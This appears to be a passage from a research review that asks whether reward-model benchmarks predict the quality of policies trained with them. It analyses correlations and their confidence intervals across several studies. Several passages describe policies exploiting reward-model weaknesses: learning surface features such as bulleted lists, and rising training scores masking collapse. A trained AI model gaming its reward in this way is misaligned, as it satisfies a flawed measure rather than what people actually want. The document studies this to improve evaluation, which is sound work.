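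Accuracy on PPE's human votes correlated with the policies' ratings at 0.77, higher than any measure based on correct answers. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences within such a narrow range may mean little.

The trained policies had ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original, though those differences are within the margin of error. A reward model can therefore rank well on a leaderboard without visibly improving the policy trained with it.

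PPE's test also closely matched the outcome it was meant to predict, because the test votes, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and the final votes all came from LMArena. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many categories of prompt, and the best of many correlations tends to look stronger than it really is.

They found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted its policy's rating better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites this result as a reason to build leaderboards designed to find shortcomings. With nine models, the improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is too small to establish that the weaker categories are the better predictor.

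DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so PPE's reward models never scored text from a policy that was changing in response to those scores. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Four reward models of very different accuracy

Liu and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to relabel HH-RLHF, also trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with four reward models of about seven billion parameters. They compared the policies on their cleaned test set in two ways. Starling-34B, another reward model, scored the responses, and three postgraduates compared them with the dataset's chosen responses:

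| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy's score from Starling-34B | People preferred the policy's response | People preferred the dataset's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models gave better policies, which seems to contradict the PPO results for RewardBench 2. But the reward models here varied much more in accuracy, and one did worse than guessing. Both experiments fit the view that accuracy separates poor reward models from adequate ones.

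Starling-34B's scores are questionable evidence about a policy trained with its smaller relative, Starling-7B. The human comparisons are more convincing, although the top two policies tied on wins. On helpfulness prompts, even Starling-34B gave the Pythia policy a higher score than the Starling-7B policy (−7.2 against −7.5), although Pythia's accuracy there was eight points lower. Four models would also fall into a predicted order by chance one time in 24.

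The policy trained with Beaver-7B received the highest scores during training, and the one trained with Starling-7B received the lowest. Their final quality was in the reverse order, so a developer cannot use these scores to compare policies.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a reward model explains its verdicts, we can check its reasons as well as its choices. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly picks a sympathetic response over a clinical one, but does so because the sympathetic response uses a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add lists instead of sympathy.

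To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. Gemini then judged whether a reward model's explanation identified the same decisive factors. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs with both the right verdict and a matching explanation:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons)

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on pairs from HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But RRM-32B's reasons did not match in 59.0% of the pairs it got right, so its fidelity score was 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. When each model supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy, scores rose steadily during training in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

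Across all the reward models used for policy training, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the policies' results, while accuracy correlated at only 0.366. The figures for RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes were similar.

These correlations appear to rest on seven reward models, and much of the gap between accuracy and the fidelity score comes from one of them, RRM-32B, which was right for the wrong reasons. Among the other six, accuracy correlates with policy results nearly as strongly as the fidelity score does (about 0.81 versus 0.90). The fidelity score is still useful, since its purpose is to detect models like RRM-32B.

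Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the score partly measures agreement with Gemini. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because other advanced models usually gave reasons that matched the reference explanations.

They also trained reward models to give matching reasons. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when its reasons also matched raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the mismatched share to 29.2%. The language model trained with this second version averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the first.

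### How few models the correlations rest on

A correlation from a handful of models is very uncertain. A standard method converts the correlation r to z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3) for n models, and then converts the ends of the interval back. This gives:

| Comparison | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 result | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
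| RewardBench 2 score and PPO result, strong matched models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes and DPO result | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 and policy result, R-Align | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and policy result, R-Align | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

Only the best-of-16 correlation is precise, and even its interval should be wider, because many of the 113 reward models were probably variations on a few recipes. The intervals for accuracy in PPE and R-Align overlap so much that the two studies do not contradict each other. Each study also used a single starting policy, so none of the intervals reflects how much the results might change with a different one.

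### Users with different preferences

Most benchmarks score reward models as if one response were best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adjusts when a prompt calls for a different style. Each of its 1,097 items has four AI-written responses that vary in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

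The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response out of four 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97% (guessing would give 50%), but picked the intended response out of four only 49.16% of the time. This shows how much harder it is to pick the best of four responses than the better of two.

Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways. The same Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that wrote out a full ranking, achieved the 49.27% but gave identical rankings in only 16% of cases. A policy trained with such an inconsistent judge could receive different training signals for the same request, depending on its wording. This is a conjecture, because Zhou and Li trained no policies. All the responses and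 tailored prompts are also synthetic.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) concerns preferences that the prompt doesn't state. Each of its 2,830 pairs starts from a real user's question and a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers the points and one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%.

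By default, the reward models received no information about the user, so the default test doesn't measure how well they use it. They may have scored above chance partly because the chosen responses were better in general. Ma and colleagues say the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but their human raters gave the chosen responses higher marks for helpfulness (about 4.9 out of 5, against 4.4) and for factual accuracy. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered the reward models' accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes.

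Ma and colleagues also compared benchmark rankings with policy results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They describe this as strong evidence that the benchmark predicts policy quality, but they tested only six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but none of these figures is statistically distinguishable from zero.

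### What a transfer score can stand in for

None of these studies compared a full source-by-target table with policy results, so the value of a transfer score for policy training has to be inferred from benchmark accuracy. On that evidence, a transfer score can serve as a first round of screening, because a reward model that does little better than guessing on the developer's own kind of prompts is unlikely to train a good policy. For best-of-N sampling, the score can also help developers choose between adequate reward models, especially if the test involves picking the best of several responses written by the language model they will use.

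A reward model's transfer score cannot determine whose preferences a policy should serve, and it cannot replace training a policy and testing it. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model trained on Skywork's data scored 65.8 on RewardBench 2, and two trained with the same settings on Tulu's data scored 58.9 and 60.0. All three used the same base model as the policy, but the Skywork model produced the worst policy, which scored 58.5 compared with 60.3 and 59.5 for the others. This was probably because its training prompts differed from those used in PPO.
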